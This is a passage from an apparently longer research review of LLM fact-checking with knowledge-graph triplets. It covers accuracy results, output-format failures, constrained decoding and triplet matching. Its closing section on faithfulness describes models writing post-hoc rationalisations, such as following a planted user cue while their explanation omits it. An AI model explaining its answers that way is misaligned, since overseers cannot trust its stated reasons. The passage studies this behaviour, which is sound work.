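| Substitution (one entity swapped for another) | 132 | 87.12 | 80.30 | 87.12 | 90.15 |
| All | 300 | 71.67 | 84.33 | 74.67 | 84.00 |

Existence claims make up less than a quarter of the sample but account for more than half of the net gain for both models. On the other 230 claims, the gain was about 6 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 5 for GPT-4.1-mini. The splits on these claims were 39 to 25 and 31 to 19. The same test gives a p-value of about 0.1 for each, so the evidence that triplets help on claims other than existence claims is weak.

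Some of the benefit on existence claims also comes from the way FactKG defines a correct answer. Without triplets, the model interpreted the claim "Keith Haring had a predecessor" as being about artistic influence. DBpedia uses "predecessor" for someone who held the same post earlier and lists none for Haring, so the correct label is "refuted". The model without triplets also gave no verdict on "What is the name of Pat Screen's spouse?", which is a question, though FactKG includes it as a claim. The triplets showed the model what the database contains, and the database determines the label. A journalist checking a politician's speech wouldn't get this part of the gain.

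GPT-4.1-mini was no more accurate on multi-hop claims with the triplets, which corrected nine of its verdicts and made nine others wrong. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest that the list may have lacked the middle links of a chain because it included only triplets containing an entity from the claim. That could explain failures on long chains. But when two triplets connect two entities named in the claim, each triplet contains one of those entities, so the list should include both. Some of the failures therefore probably came from the model not combining the triplets it had.

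GPT-4.1-mini with triplets was also much better at rejecting claims than at accepting them. Its accuracy was 93.79% on refuted claims and 69.92% on supported ones, which works out to 11 false claims accepted and 37 true claims rejected. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that it is easier to detect that a fact is absent than to confirm that it is present. Alternatively, the model may have answered "refuted" whenever it failed to find a matching triplet. That would often give the right answer on FactKG, especially in this sample, where 59% of the claims were refuted. With equal numbers of supported and refuted claims, the same model would have scored about 82% instead of 84%.

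### Why this isn't a test of explaining

Both conditions asked for an explanation, so the experiment has no verdict-only condition for comparison. The two prompts, printed in the appendix, each ask for a structured reply with a "verdict" field followed by an "explanation" field. Upadhyay and colleagues describe the version with triplets as chain-of-thought reasoning, but a model that follows the template gives its verdict before it cites any triplets. Unlike o1, neither model reasons at length before replying, so the citations came too late to produce the gain.

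The prompts also differed in more than the evidence. The instructions in the claim-only prompt were to use memory, answer "True" or "False", and make an educated guess if the claim was vague. Those in the other prompt were to reason only from the triplets, cite them by number, and answer "SUPPORTED" or "REFUTED". Both prompts included worked examples, but the second prompt's examples showed how to judge a claim from a list of triplets. A fair comparison would have changed one of these things at a time. The evidence is still the most likely cause of the gain, since a model could hardly have memorized whether DBpedia lists a religion for Mo Courtney.

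Triplets can raise accuracy a great deal when the model explains nothing. Upadhyay and colleagues also trained BERT, a small language model from 2018 that in this setup outputs only a label. Given each claim followed by its triplets as text, BERT correctly labelled 92.68% of FactKG's 9,041 test claims. *DARE* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 65.20% for BERT trained on the claims alone. The figures come from different training runs, but the 27-point gap is too large for that to matter much. BERT had the advantage of training on about 86,000 claims, so its lead over the GPT models doesn't mean that explaining lowers accuracy.

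Accuracy also depends on how the triplets are presented to the model. When Upadhyay and colleagues gave the same evidence to a graph neural network, a model that works directly on entities and the links between them, accuracy fell to about 70% overall and was close to 50% on negated claims. They suggest that a network which passes information along existing links has trouble representing a missing one, while BERT can compare the words of the claim with those of each triplet.

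A long list can also be hard to learn from. BERT reads at most 512 tokens, and about half of the FactKG examples are longer than that. Upadhyay and colleagues trained several versions on the same 9,645 claims and tested all of them with the full lists. The version trained on full lists, cut off at the limit, scored 52.70%, while the version trained on ten triplets picked at random from each list scored 73.48%. Choosing the ten mainly by how many words they shared with the claim raised the score to 77.54%, and having GPT-4.1-mini help choose them added only 1.31 points more, for 78.85%. Most of the improvement therefore came from shortening the list. With the full training set, BERT reached its 92.68% despite the same cut-off lists.

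### DARE: choosing triplets and arguing both sides

Li and colleagues' system, DARE, uses Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in three roles. As the retriever, the model receives all triplets attached to the entities in the claim and selects the most relevant. As the reasoner, it generates a case that the selected triplets support the claim, then a case that they refute it, and gives each side a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the best scores for the two sides differ by at least 0.5, the model acts as the controller and picks the verdict. Otherwise, the system adds the entities it has just found and searches again, for up to five rounds.

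One of the claims was "Aaron Boogaard was from Canada where one of the languages spoken is French". In the first round, the system found a triplet giving Canada as his birthplace but nothing about languages, and the scores were 0.55 for the claim and 0.45 against it. In the second round, it searched the triplets about Canada and found one listing French as a language. The scores changed to 0.95 for and 0.10 against, and the system correctly accepted the claim.

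DARE scored 88.12% on the FactKG test set. The best earlier system in Li and colleagues' comparison, which has GPT-4o write small programs to search the graph, scored 86.82%. DARE's scores for the five claim types average 87.8%, so its lead may be closer to one point than the reported 1.3. It did best on existence claims, with 95.23%, and worst on multi-hop claims, with 77.28%. Li and colleagues describe the result as state of the art. BERT scored higher on the same test set, with 92.68%, but unlike DARE it needs claims to train on.

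The score doesn't show how much the triplets contributed. Li and colleagues report no claim-only result for Qwen3-8B on FactKG, and their prompt tells the model to use its own knowledge when the triplets are irrelevant. The prompt also asks for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. That reasoning could have influenced the answer, but every version of the system includes it.

Removing other parts of the system one at a time lowered accuracy. It fell by 24.92 points when the reasoner considered only one side, by 18.01 points when the system stopped after one round, and by 15.91 points when the retriever forwarded every triplet instead of selecting among them.

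These losses are surprisingly large. Without the opposing argument, DARE's accuracy would be 63.2%, lower than that of BERT trained on claims alone. Li and colleagues say this version accepted far too many claims because it overestimated the supporting evidence. In the experiment with 300 claims, GPT-4.1-mini instead rejected too many. Both models received triplets from DBpedia, so the model or the instructions must determine the direction of the bias. Giving a model relevant facts evidently doesn't ensure that it compares them properly with the claim.

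Extra rounds should matter most for multi-hop claims, but those claims cannot account for the whole 18-point loss from stopping after one round. DARE's correct answers on them contribute only 16 points to its total accuracy, so the loss would have been smaller even if all of those answers had become wrong. The extra rounds must also have helped with other types of claim, such as conjunctions like the Boogaard claim. They may also let the retriever select a useful triplet that it missed the first time.

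Li and colleagues also tested DARE on Fact-FOLX-KG, a dataset with many claims that involve counting, comparison or words such as "every". In their results, BERT's accuracy on simple claims with no such logic was 78.50% when trained without graph evidence and 92.25% when trained with it. On the other four types of claim, the evidence changed BERT's accuracy by about 4 points at most, and accuracy fell on two of them. Triplets make it easy to check whether a stated fact is in the graph, but the model still has to do the counting.

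Two earlier systems built on GPT-4o did worse on this dataset than GPT-4o alone, which scored 62.47% without evidence. The system that writes search programs scored 44.84% with evidence, and another that reasons over retrieved triplets scored 53.61%. The program-writing system beat GPT-4o alone on simple claims, 93.51% to 73.25%, but scored 30.27% on one group of counting claims, where GPT-4o alone scored 60.69%. That low score suggests the system often failed to turn the claim into a working search. DARE scored 79.26% overall, so the graph did contain useful evidence.

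### When the triplet is the claim

Sometimes the triplet itself is the claim being checked. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation* (Shami, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) introduces FactCheck, a set of 13,530 triplets that models must judge true or false. A language model turns each triplet into a sentence and writes questions about it, a program searches the web, and the verdict model receives passages from the ten most relevant pages. To avoid circular checking, the program discards pages from the graph's own sources, such as Wikipedia for DBpedia triplets.

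Shami and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On FactBench, the part of the collection with nearly equal numbers of true and false triplets, every model did better with web evidence than with a direct question alone. GPT-4o mini's F1 score rose from 0.52 to 0.91 on true triplets and from 0.72 to 0.90 on false ones.

The results were much less clear on 9,344 triplets from DBpedia. The F1 score on false triplets rose for all five models, but by no more than 0.06, and stayed below 0.40. On true triplets, the score rose for three models and fell for two, including Gemma 2, which dropped from 0.85 to 0.79. Shami and colleagues suggest that DBpedia's variety makes searching harder, as these triplets use 1,092 relations and those in FactBench only ten. The errors may also be harder to spot, because they are mistakes that people found in the graph itself,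 while the false triplets in FactBench are altered versions of true ones.

The third part, from a graph called YAGO, has too few false triplets to measure how well models find them. About 99% of its 1,386 triplets are true, leaving roughly 14 false ones, so even a method that rarely rejects true triplets will reject far more true ones than false ones. No method scored above 0.03 on false triplets.

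FactCheck therefore measures whether web evidence helps models judge triplets. It provides no evidence that models judge other claims better when they receive or write triplets.

### Triplets extracted from text

When the evidence is an article, a program can extract triplets from it and add them to the prompt. The triplets may make the connections between facts easier to follow, but they also leave out information. For example, "Curie shared the 1903 physics prize with her husband and Henri Becquerel" might become (Marie Curie, award received, Nobel Prize in Physics). This triplet omits the year and the other winners, so it cannot be used to check a claim about either.

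In *ZeFaV*, Luu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with Llama 3 70B. They first fine-tuned a language model to extract triplets using a fixed list of relations. To select relevant triplets from the evidence, their program followed links outwards from the entities in the claim. A separate step rewrote the evidence as an outline, with related facts nested under one another. The final prompt contained the original text, the outline, the triplets and an instruction to think step by step before answering.

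They then removed parts of the prompt, while keeping the same model and claims. These were the F1 scores on HOVER and a version of FEVEROUS:

| What the prompt contained | HOVER, two facts | HOVER, three facts | HOVER, four facts | FEVEROUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, outline and triplets | 77.85 | 70.61 | 67.47 | 86.74 |
| Text and outline | 76.78 | 72.03 | 67.64 | 86.89 |
| Text and triplets | 76.16 | 69.72 | 66.70 | 85.11 |
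| Outline and triplets | 71.31 | 67.41 | 61.62 | 75.97 |
| Outline only | 71.57 | 68.30 | 63.59 | 76.11 |
| Triplets only | 61.61 | 56.64 | 55.16 | 59.80 |

Comparing rows that differ only in whether the prompt includes triplets shows the triplets' effect. When the model had the text and the outline, adding triplets raised the score by about 1 point on two-fact claims and lowered it on the other three tests. When it had only the outline, adding triplets lowered all four scores. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but seven of the eight are decreases.

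Triplets improved the score only on claims that need the fewest linked facts, which contradicts the idea that they help most when a claim requires several. Luu and colleagues write that both the outline and the triplets help on two-fact and four-fact claims. On four-fact claims, the outline did help, but the triplets lowered the score from 67.64 to 67.47.

The bottom row shows how much the extraction lost: with triplets alone, the model scored 59.80 on FEVEROUS, about 25 points lower than with text and triplets. A better extractor might lose less. But since the text was already in the prompt, the triplets could add little unless the model was struggling to find the relevant facts. ZeFaV didn't test the text alone, so the table doesn't show whether triplets help when there is no outline.

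A newer system uses extracted triplets to decide what to ask about the evidence. In *KG-CRAFT*, Lourenço, Paes and colleagues (2026) used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, to extract triplets from each claim and its accompanying news reports, and to give each entity a type, such as "organisation". Their program then swapped one entity in a triplet from the claim for another of the same type to make a contrastive question, which asks why something is the case rather than an alternative.

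In the paper's example, the claim is that American football players did not stand for the national anthem until the Defense Department started paying the league for patriotic displays in 2009. One resulting question is why the department paid the league rather than the San Francisco 49ers. The program selects five questions that are relevant but not too similar to one another. A language model answers them from the reports, then condenses the answers into a paragraph. The verdict model receives only the claim, this paragraph and descriptions of the labels, not the triplets.

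Lourenço and colleagues compared the full process with giving each model the original reports. They used LIAR-RAW, which has six labels, and RAW-FC, which has three. The table gives F1 scores.

| Verdict model | LIAR-RAW, reports | LIAR-RAW, KG-CRAFT | RAW-FC, reports | RAW-FC, KG-CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.52 | 60.99 | 54.94 | 66.67 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.42 | 72.36 | 56.50 | 68.98 |
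| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.40 | 73.87 | 54.08 | 81.58 |

All three models improved on both datasets. KG-CRAFT adds questions, answers and a summary as well as triplets, so the gains could come from any of these steps. To isolate the role of the triplets, Lourenço and colleagues had a language model write the five questions directly from the claim and reports, and kept the other steps the same. With these questions, the F1 score on LIAR-RAW was 27.79 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 29.68 for Llama, slightly lower than with the reports alone. If this result holds up, nearly all of the gain on that dataset depends on using the triplets to form the questions.

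This result calls for caution. The language model's questions and the graph-based questions scored about the same on an automatic measure of question quality (2.04 and 2.02 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet), yet one set more than doubled the F1 score and the other had no effect.

The number of questions also made little difference. On a two-label version of LIAR-RAW, using one question instead of five lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 score by 1.24%, and using ten raised it by 1.68%. It is unclear why a single question from the graph helps so much when five reasonable questions from a language model don't help at all.

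The size of the gain is also surprising. The best earlier system in their comparison scored 31.40 on LIAR-RAW, where a model has to distinguish "half true" from "barely true", and KG-CRAFT more than doubled that. Answering the question about the 49ers doesn't seem likely to help a model make such a fine distinction, especially since the question presupposes that the Defense Department paid the league. Lourenço and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine the quality of the extracted graphs. Another group would need to reproduce the result before it could count as strong evidence for triplets.

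ZeFaV and KG-CRAFT use triplets differently, which may explain why their results differ. In ZeFaV, the triplets repeat facts from text the model already has. In KG-CRAFT, they direct the model to particular parts of the reports before it writes a summary. This could help when each claim comes with a dozen or more reports, most of them only loosely relevant.

### Triplets the model gives as its reasons

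*ClaimVer* (Dammu, Naidu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that returns triplets with every verdict. The system divides a passage into separate claims and searches Wikidata for paths of up to three links between the entities mentioned in the passage. A fine-tuned language model then copies out each claim, labels it, lists the relevant triplets and writes a short rationale. A claim is labelled "attributable" if the triplets fully support it, "contradictory" if they contradict it, and "extrapolatory" if they don't settle it.

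Dammu and colleagues built ClaimVer mainly to help readers see which part of a passage is wrong and why. In a post that blames vaccines for a rise in autism, for example, ClaimVer marks the claim about vaccines as contradictory and leaves the claims about rising numbers undecided.

ClaimVer's required format puts each claim's label before its triplets, as in the FactKG experiment by Upadhyay and colleagues. The triplets therefore can't influence that label, although they could influence later labels in the same reply. Training on triplets may still have changed how the model judges claims, since Seo and colleagues found signs that training on explanations can improve a model's verdicts when it gives no explanation.

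The listed triplets do affect ClaimVer's score for a passage, which runs from 0 to 1. An undecided claim adds nothing to the score if the model lists no triplets for it, but raises it if the model lists at least one. For a passage with a single undecided claim, listing a triplet that matches the claim closely (0.8 on the system's own scale) would raise the score from 0.50 to 0.69, even though the claim's label would stay the same and the triplet would not show whether the claim is true.

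To measure the effect of writing triplets, an experiment would have one model judge the same claims with the same evidence and change only the required output. Upadhyay and colleagues asked for an explanation in both conditions, and Li and colleagues kept the reasoning in every version of DARE, so neither study measures this effect.

The closest evidence comes from DARE, where the model selects the relevant triplets before it argues about a claim. Removing this step lowered accuracy by 15.91 points. Listing the relevant triplets before the verdict might help for the same reason. But DARE also removes the unselected triplets from later prompts, whereas a model that only cites triplets in its reply still has the full list in its prompt. Without selection, DARE would also have more irrelevant entities to follow in each new round. The benefit from citing triplets in a single reply is therefore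 probably much smaller than 16 points.

A proper test would need at least three conditions, all with the same evidence: the model gives only a verdict, a verdict and then triplets, or triplets and then a verdict. The second condition controls for the effect of simply asking for triplets. A fourth, in which the model writes a sentence of free text before the verdict, would show whether triplets improve accuracy more than an ordinary explanation does.

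Such a test would also need more than 300 claims. Suppose that requiring triplets changes whether the verdict is right on one claim in ten, sometimes for better and sometimes for worse. An experimenter using McNemar's test would then need nearly 900 claims to have an 80% chance of detecting a net difference of 3 points. With 300 claims, the difference would have to be about 5 points to give the same chance of detection.

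The effect may well depend on the type of claim. For "Marie Curie was born in Paris", the Warsaw triplet puts the deciding fact right before the verdict, and the model only has to compare two cities. "Keith Haring had a predecessor" is refuted because the graph contains no such triplet, and a triplet can't express that absence. A model required to give one anyway has to cite something irrelevant, invent a predecessor or break the required format. Inventing a predecessor before giving the verdict could change a correct "refuted" to a wrong "supported".

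## What happens when the output does not have the required form?

A model that must cite a triplet for the claim "Keith Haring had a predecessor" may write "none found" instead of the subject, relation and object that a program requires. A reply outside the required form is called a non-canonical output. Formats with more requirements give a model more ways to fail, and how an experimenter counts these failures can determine whether explanations seem to improve accuracy.

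### Six ways to break the format

Suppose a prompt asks for a verdict on "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes and was born in Paris". The verdict must be "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". The reply must also include a triplet and be written entirely in JSON, a text format with named fields that programs can read.

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| A label outside the allowed set | "Half true" |
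| A verdict cut off or missing | An explanation that reaches the length limit before the model gives a verdict |
| Unreadable JSON | `{"verdict": "refuted", "triplet": ["Marie Curie", "place of birth", "Warsaw"` (no closing brackets) |
| A malformed or vague triplet | (She, place of birth, a city in Europe) |
| Names that don't match the knowledge graph | (Maria Skłodowska, born in, Warszawa), where the graph has (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw) |
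| An explanation that contradicts its own verdict | "Supported. Curie was born in Warsaw, not Paris." |

The first three problems leave a program without a verdict it can score. The other three leave a usable verdict, so they lower accuracy only if the program rejects the whole reply.

"Half true" is a sensible description of the Curie claim, so models may write it. Fontana, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking*, found during setup that asking for a label often gave inconsistent outputs. They asked for a score from 0 to 100 instead and counted anything above 50 as true. This prevents invented labels, but a model can still leave out the score or give a number outside the range. The scheme also hides uncertainty, because a score of 50 counts as false even when it means the model is unsure.

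A contradiction between the explanation and the verdict is harder to notice because the reply has the required form. If the explanation comes first, a contradiction means that the verdict didn't follow from the stated reasons. If the verdict comes first, the model may have produced the right birthplace only after producing the verdict. A program that reads only the verdict field will miss the contradiction in either case. One way to look for contradictions is to have a language model review the complete reply and correct errors in the explanation or the verdict. The failure rates below mostly count replies without a usable verdict, so they are little help in estimating how common contradictions are.

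### How often models break the format

Fontana and colleagues tested four open models on claims from fact-checking organisations. Each model had to write an explanation and then a score, in JSON. Their account of the method puts replies with no usable result at about 1%, but their results show far more. These are the median shares of faulty replies across the prompts they tried:

| Task | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Mixtral 8x7B |
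|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an article is about the claim | 24.1% | 0.3% | 39.3% |
| Give a verdict using a fact-checking article | 39.2% | 6.6% | 37.0% |
| Check the claim, with or without a web search | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.1% |

The fourth model, Mistral 7B, produced so many faulty replies that Fontana and colleagues moved its results to the supplement.

The third task produced few failures, even though it has the most complicated format, in which the model may have to write a search request before it answers. This is probably because its prompts are shorter. Prompts for the first two tasks usually include an entire article, and Fontana and colleagues observed that smaller models struggle to keep to a format after a long text. They added a reminder of the format at the end of each prompt, which helped. Model size alone doesn't explain the differences, because Mixtral has several times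 as many parameters as Llama 3 8B but failed more often on two of the three tasks.

Some of the faults may be replies that were cut off before the score, because Fontana and colleagues limited each reply to 256 tokens and the explanation came first. But they also report that a token limit reduced faults in three of the models and increased them only in Mistral 7B, so it is unclear how many faults had this cause.

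The failure rate also depends on the program that reads the replies. When a model gave several answers, Fontana and colleagues' program kept the last complete one. It also changed single quotation marks to double ones, which JSON requires. A rule that changed all single quotation marks would also replace the apostrophe in a word like "wasn't" in an explanation.

Two other studies measured format failures in judging tasks, where a language model assesses another model's reply. They didn't test fact-checking, so their failure rates may not apply to it, but the outputs similarly consisted of an explanation and a short verdict.

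Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, asked 37 models for four formats: a verdict at the end of the reply, a verdict in double brackets, a JSON object with other text around it, and JSON alone. Most models with at least 1.5 billion parameters managed the brackets and the JSON with other text around it. Only a few consistently returned JSON alone, and the results for a verdict at the end were inconsistent. Biskupski and Kleber then kept the models that included valid JSON in at least 90% of their replies, which left 30. The seven they dropped all had 3 billion parameters or fewer.

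The test used only 15 items. If each model answered each item once, two failures would get it dropped, but one would not. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 10% would then have about a 45% chance of being dropped, so the test separates very bad models from good ones but can't rank those near the cutoff.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models, also had trouble with JSON. It left out closing brackets and put stray spaces in field names and verdicts. Biskupski and Kleber didn't want to exclude such a strong model so early, so they changed their program to tolerate these errors. This was reasonable, but it means the result of "30 out of 37" depends on the program as well as the models.

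*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reports the highest failure rate for a strong model. Ayyagari had models choose the better of two replies. In a pilot with 80 prompts, about 24% of the verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro were unreadable, compared with about 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Many of Gemini's replies reached the 4,096-token limit before giving the verdict, which came at the end. A normal explanation for this task takes a few hundred tokens. Ayyagari attributes the long replies to the model repeating itself, and links the repetition to his setting its hidden reasoning budget to the minimum. He warns that the 24% doesn't represent the model's normal behaviour.

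Most items still had at least nine readable verdicts out of ten, so most of the failures must have come from a minority of items. Ayyagari found no identifiable type of prompt that accounted for these failures. When failures cluster like this, discarding unreadable replies removes almost all the replies for some items and none for others.

### How scoring can reverse a conclusion

An invented example shows how much the counting of unreadable replies can matter. An experimenter tests two formats on the same 300 claims. The format that asks for a verdict and triplets gives 216 correct verdicts and 30 unreadable replies. The verdict-only format gives 231 correct verdicts and no unreadable replies, for an accuracy of 77%.

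If the experimenter drops the unreadable replies, accuracy with the triplet format is 216 ÷ 270 = 80%, and triplets appear to raise accuracy by 3 points. If the experimenter instead counts them as wrong, the same set of replies gives 216 ÷ 300 = 72%, and triplets appear to lower accuracy by 5 points.

Dropping the replies also makes the comparison unfair, because the two formats are no longer scored on the same claims. Suppose the 30 missing claims were hard, and the verdict-only format was right on 12 of them. It was then right on 219 of the other 270, or 81.1%. On those 270 claims, triplets appear to lower accuracy by about 1 point, even with the unreadable replies still left out.

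Counting failures as wrong makes sense for a system in use, since a reader who gets no verdict has not been helped. An experimenter testing whether citing triplets improves a model's judgement could instead repair the format or ask the model again. If 15 of the 30 recovered verdicts were right, both formats would score 77%. Random guessing between two labels would get 15 right on average.

A real fact-checking study shows a similar reversal, although the missing verdicts in it were not format failures. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, gave five models 61,514 claims in 30 languages, without evidence. The models could answer "true", "false" or "no verdict". The last column of this table multiplies each model's accuracy by the share of claims it answered:

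| Model | Accuracy when it gave a verdict | No verdict | Correct, out of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.31% | 43.02% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.44% | 16.57% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.82% | 10.36% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.55% | 25.57% | 40.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.41% | 36.68% | 33.8% |

The calculation assumes that the reported accuracy excludes claims with no verdict. This must be true for GPT-4o, which answered only 57% of the claims and so couldn't have been right on 73% of all claims. GPT-4o has the highest accuracy in the first column but ranks third in the last column, behind GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smallest Llama model.

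The last column penalises GPT-4o for answering "no verdict", even though this was an allowed answer and often a reasonable one for a model without evidence. A fact-checking organisation might well prefer a system that passes difficult claims to a person over one that guesses. An unreadable reply doesn't have this advantage, so a study should report abstentions and format failures separately, along with accuracy under both ways of counting.

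Saju and colleagues reduced format failures by adjusting each model's prompt until the model returned the expected labels. Mixtral's final prompt specifies labels "in English", presumably because the model had given some answers in other languages. A comparison of formats would need prompts adjusted just as carefully for each format.

### What constrained decoding repairs

Constrained decoding prevents many format failures. Before the model writes each token, a program blocks every token that could not lead to a reply in the required form. For example, once the model has opened a verdict field, the program might permit only the three labels.

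Let *p*(*t*) be the model's probability for token *t*, and let *A* be the set of permitted tokens. The probability of a permitted token becomes

p′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) ÷ Σₛ *p*(*s*), where the sum runs over all tokens *s* in *A*

Every other token gets a probability of zero.

Suppose each label is a single token, and the model gives "half-true" a probability of 0.5, "supported" 0.3 and "refuted" 0.2. If constrained decoding permits only "supported" and "refuted", their probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4. The model will then most likely answer "supported", which is a valid label but wrong for the Curie claim. Accuracy stays the same if invalid replies were already counted as wrong. If the experimenter had been excluding them, accuracy may fall, even though the system now answers more claims.

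Many AI companies offer this kind of control as "structured output", where the user supplies a schema that describes the required fields and permitted values. After his pilot, Ayyagari used a schema for Gemini and a similar mechanism for the Claude models. At least 99.8% of verdicts were then readable for every model on every benchmark, so Gemini's failure rate fell from about 24% to at most 0.2%. The later runs also covered more prompts and replies, so the comparison isn't strictly controlled, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

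It isn't obvious why the schema worked so well. A schema guarantees closing brackets only if the model finishes its reply, and a model can repeat itself inside an explanation field until it hits the token limit. Ayyagari therefore suggests that the schema also made repetition less likely. He cites earlier research that found format restrictions can change how a model behaves on reasoning tasks. Sahitaj and colleagues enforced a format in their PolitiFact study, so its accuracy figures describe models under that restriction.

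A schema can also fix the order of the fields. Ayyagari's schema put the explanation before the verdict, so the model could still reason before it chose one.

Constrained decoding can't check whether the content is true. The triplet (Marie Curie, place of birth, Paris) is false, but it has three fields in the right order and passes any test of form. A reply that combines "supported" with the Warsaw triplet also passes. A stricter program could permit only names from the knowledge graph, which would rule out "Maria Skłodowska" but not Paris. If it permitted only triplets that the graph contains, the model could still cite an irrelevant triplet but not an invented one. The program would also have to let the model cite no triplet for a claim such as the one about Haring's predecessor.

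### What makes a triplet well formed

Having three fields isn't enough to make a triplet useful. Noonan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models*, trained models to extract triplets from articles and answer questions with them. They had a language model check whether the article supported each triplet and, if so, whether the triplet had any of five faults. The examples here apply their criteria to Curie:

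| Fault | Bad triplet | Better triplet |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear reference | (She, place of birth, Warsaw) | (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw) |
| Trivial content | (Marie Curie, is, a person) | (Marie Curie, occupation, physicist) |
| Vagueness, where the text is more specific | (Marie Curie, place of birth, Europe) | (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw) |
| Malformed structure, such as a whole clause in one field | (Marie Curie, left Warsaw and moved to Paris in, 1891) | (Marie Curie, moved to Paris in, 1891) |
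| Reversed roles | (Warsaw, place of birth, Marie Curie) | (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw) |

Noonan and colleagues designed these criteria for question answering, and not all of them suit fact-checking. For example, "Marie Curie is a person" adds little to a database, but it would refute a claim that she was a fictional character.

Their instructions for extracting triplets also forbid giving the same subject and relation two different objects. Curie's two prizes would break this rule because both triplets begin (Marie Curie, award received). The model would have to write more precise relations, such as "award received in 1903" and "award received in 1911". Each lookup would then return one answer. But these triplets would be useless in a system whose graph stores both prizes under "award received", because the graph would not contain the more precise relations.

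The share of triplets that had no faults and were supported by the article varied widely. For a model with 4 billion parameters, it was 96.0% after training on examples from a stronger model. It fell to 84.3% after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to questions, although the same kind of training raised the model's average accuracy from 36.8% to 46.6%. The model used only about 5% of the triplets to produce its answers, so the reward did little to discourage errors in the rest. Removing the unsupported triplets improved accuracy slightly, which suggests that they did not cause the gain.

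AutoSchemaKG, an earlier extraction system, scored only 35.6% on the same test, mostly because of faults in form. But it wasn't built to follow these criteria, whereas the instructions used to extract Noonan and colleagues' training examples included similar criteria, such as a ban on pronouns.

### Matching free names to stored ones

A program can check a triplet against a graph only if it can tell which stored entities and relation the model's output refers to. The simplest method compares the text while ignoring capitalization, punctuation and words such as "the". This matches "The White House" with "white house" but not "Maria Skłodowska" with "Marie Curie". A list of alternative names for each entity allows the program to match the second pair too, as long as the list includes the name the model used.

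A more flexible method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to pieces of text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If *u* and *v* are two such lists, their cosine similarity is

similarity = (*u* · *v*) ÷ (|*u*| |*v*|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the lists' corresponding numbers. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths as vectors, so the similarity is at most 1. Noonan and colleagues compared each requested pair of entity and relation with the stored pairs. Their program returned up to four matches with a similarity of at least 0.6, or "unknown" if there were none.

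For two models, about 7% of lookups found no match before reinforcement learning and about 2% after it. The setting favoured low rates, because each model searched triplets it had extracted itself. Names would probably fail to match more often in DBpedia or Wikidata, where other people chose the wording. The rates also leave out lookups that found the wrong thing.

Wrong matches can do more damage to a fact-check. Suppose the graph has no birthplace for Curie but contains (Marie Curie, residence, Paris). The program looks up "Marie Curie, born in", finds that "residence" is similar enough, and returns Paris. The graph then appears to support the false claim that Curie was born in Paris. Raising the similarity threshold would prevent some of these errors but also reject more correct matches, such as "born in" with "place of birth". The best threshold depends on the graph and the embeddings,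 so an experimenter has to test it on examples with known matches.

The direction of a relation can also cause errors. To help their models find facts, Noonan and colleagues stored every triplet a second time with the subject and object swapped. For (Marie Curie, child, Irène Joliot-Curie), this adds (Irène Joliot-Curie, child, Marie Curie). A question-answering model may be able to interpret the reversed entry correctly, but a fact-checking program that takes it literally would accept the claim that Marie Curie was Irène's child.

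## Do explanations report what drove the answer?

A reply can have the required form and cite a relevant triplet, and still be a post-hoc rationalisation.

### Why faithfulness is hard to observe

A language model computes each token from billions of numbers, and experimenters have no written account of that computation to compare with the explanation.

The wording of the explanation gives little away either. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, gave a small reasoning model questions with finished answers and had it write reasoning that led to those answers. In one version, they also told it not to reveal the answer until the end. The reasoning then contained fewer of the answer's distinctive words, but by a deeper measure it depended on the answer more. That measure is the average, over all positions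 in the text, of

H(next token | question, text so far) − H(next token | question, answer, text so far)

H is entropy, which is high when many next tokens are about equally likely. If adding the answer to the model's context makes entropy much lower at each token, the answer is influencing the text. A model that gives its verdict first also has the answer in its context when it writes the explanation, so readers can't rely on style to identify a rationalisation.

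Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. They change something and see whether the model behaves as its explanation would lead one to expect. These are the main tests, applied to Curie:

| Test | What the experimenter does | Sign of an unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Planted cue | Adds "A historian believes this claim is true" to the prompt | The verdict changes to "supported", and the explanation doesn't mention the historian |
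| Altered reasoning | Changes "Warsaw" to "Paris" in the reasoning before the model gives its verdict | The verdict stays the same |
| Reversed question | Asks whether Marie Curie was born before Pierre Curie, then whether Pierre was born before Marie | The model answers "no" both times and gives a plausible reason each time |
| Prediction | Shows the explanation to a second model, which predicts the first model's verdict on a related claim | The explanation doesn't improve the prediction |

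Altering the reasoning only makes sense when the explanation comes before the verdict. The other tests work with either order.

### Planting a cue

Turpin and colleagues introduced the planted-cue test for written reasoning in 2023. They added cues to prompts, such as a suggestion from the user, to push models towards a particular answer. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) illustrates the test with an arithmetic problem. A model correctly works out 3! (3 × 2 × 1) as 6. When the user suggests that the answer is 3, the model writes "3! = 3" and chooses 3, without mentioning the suggestion.

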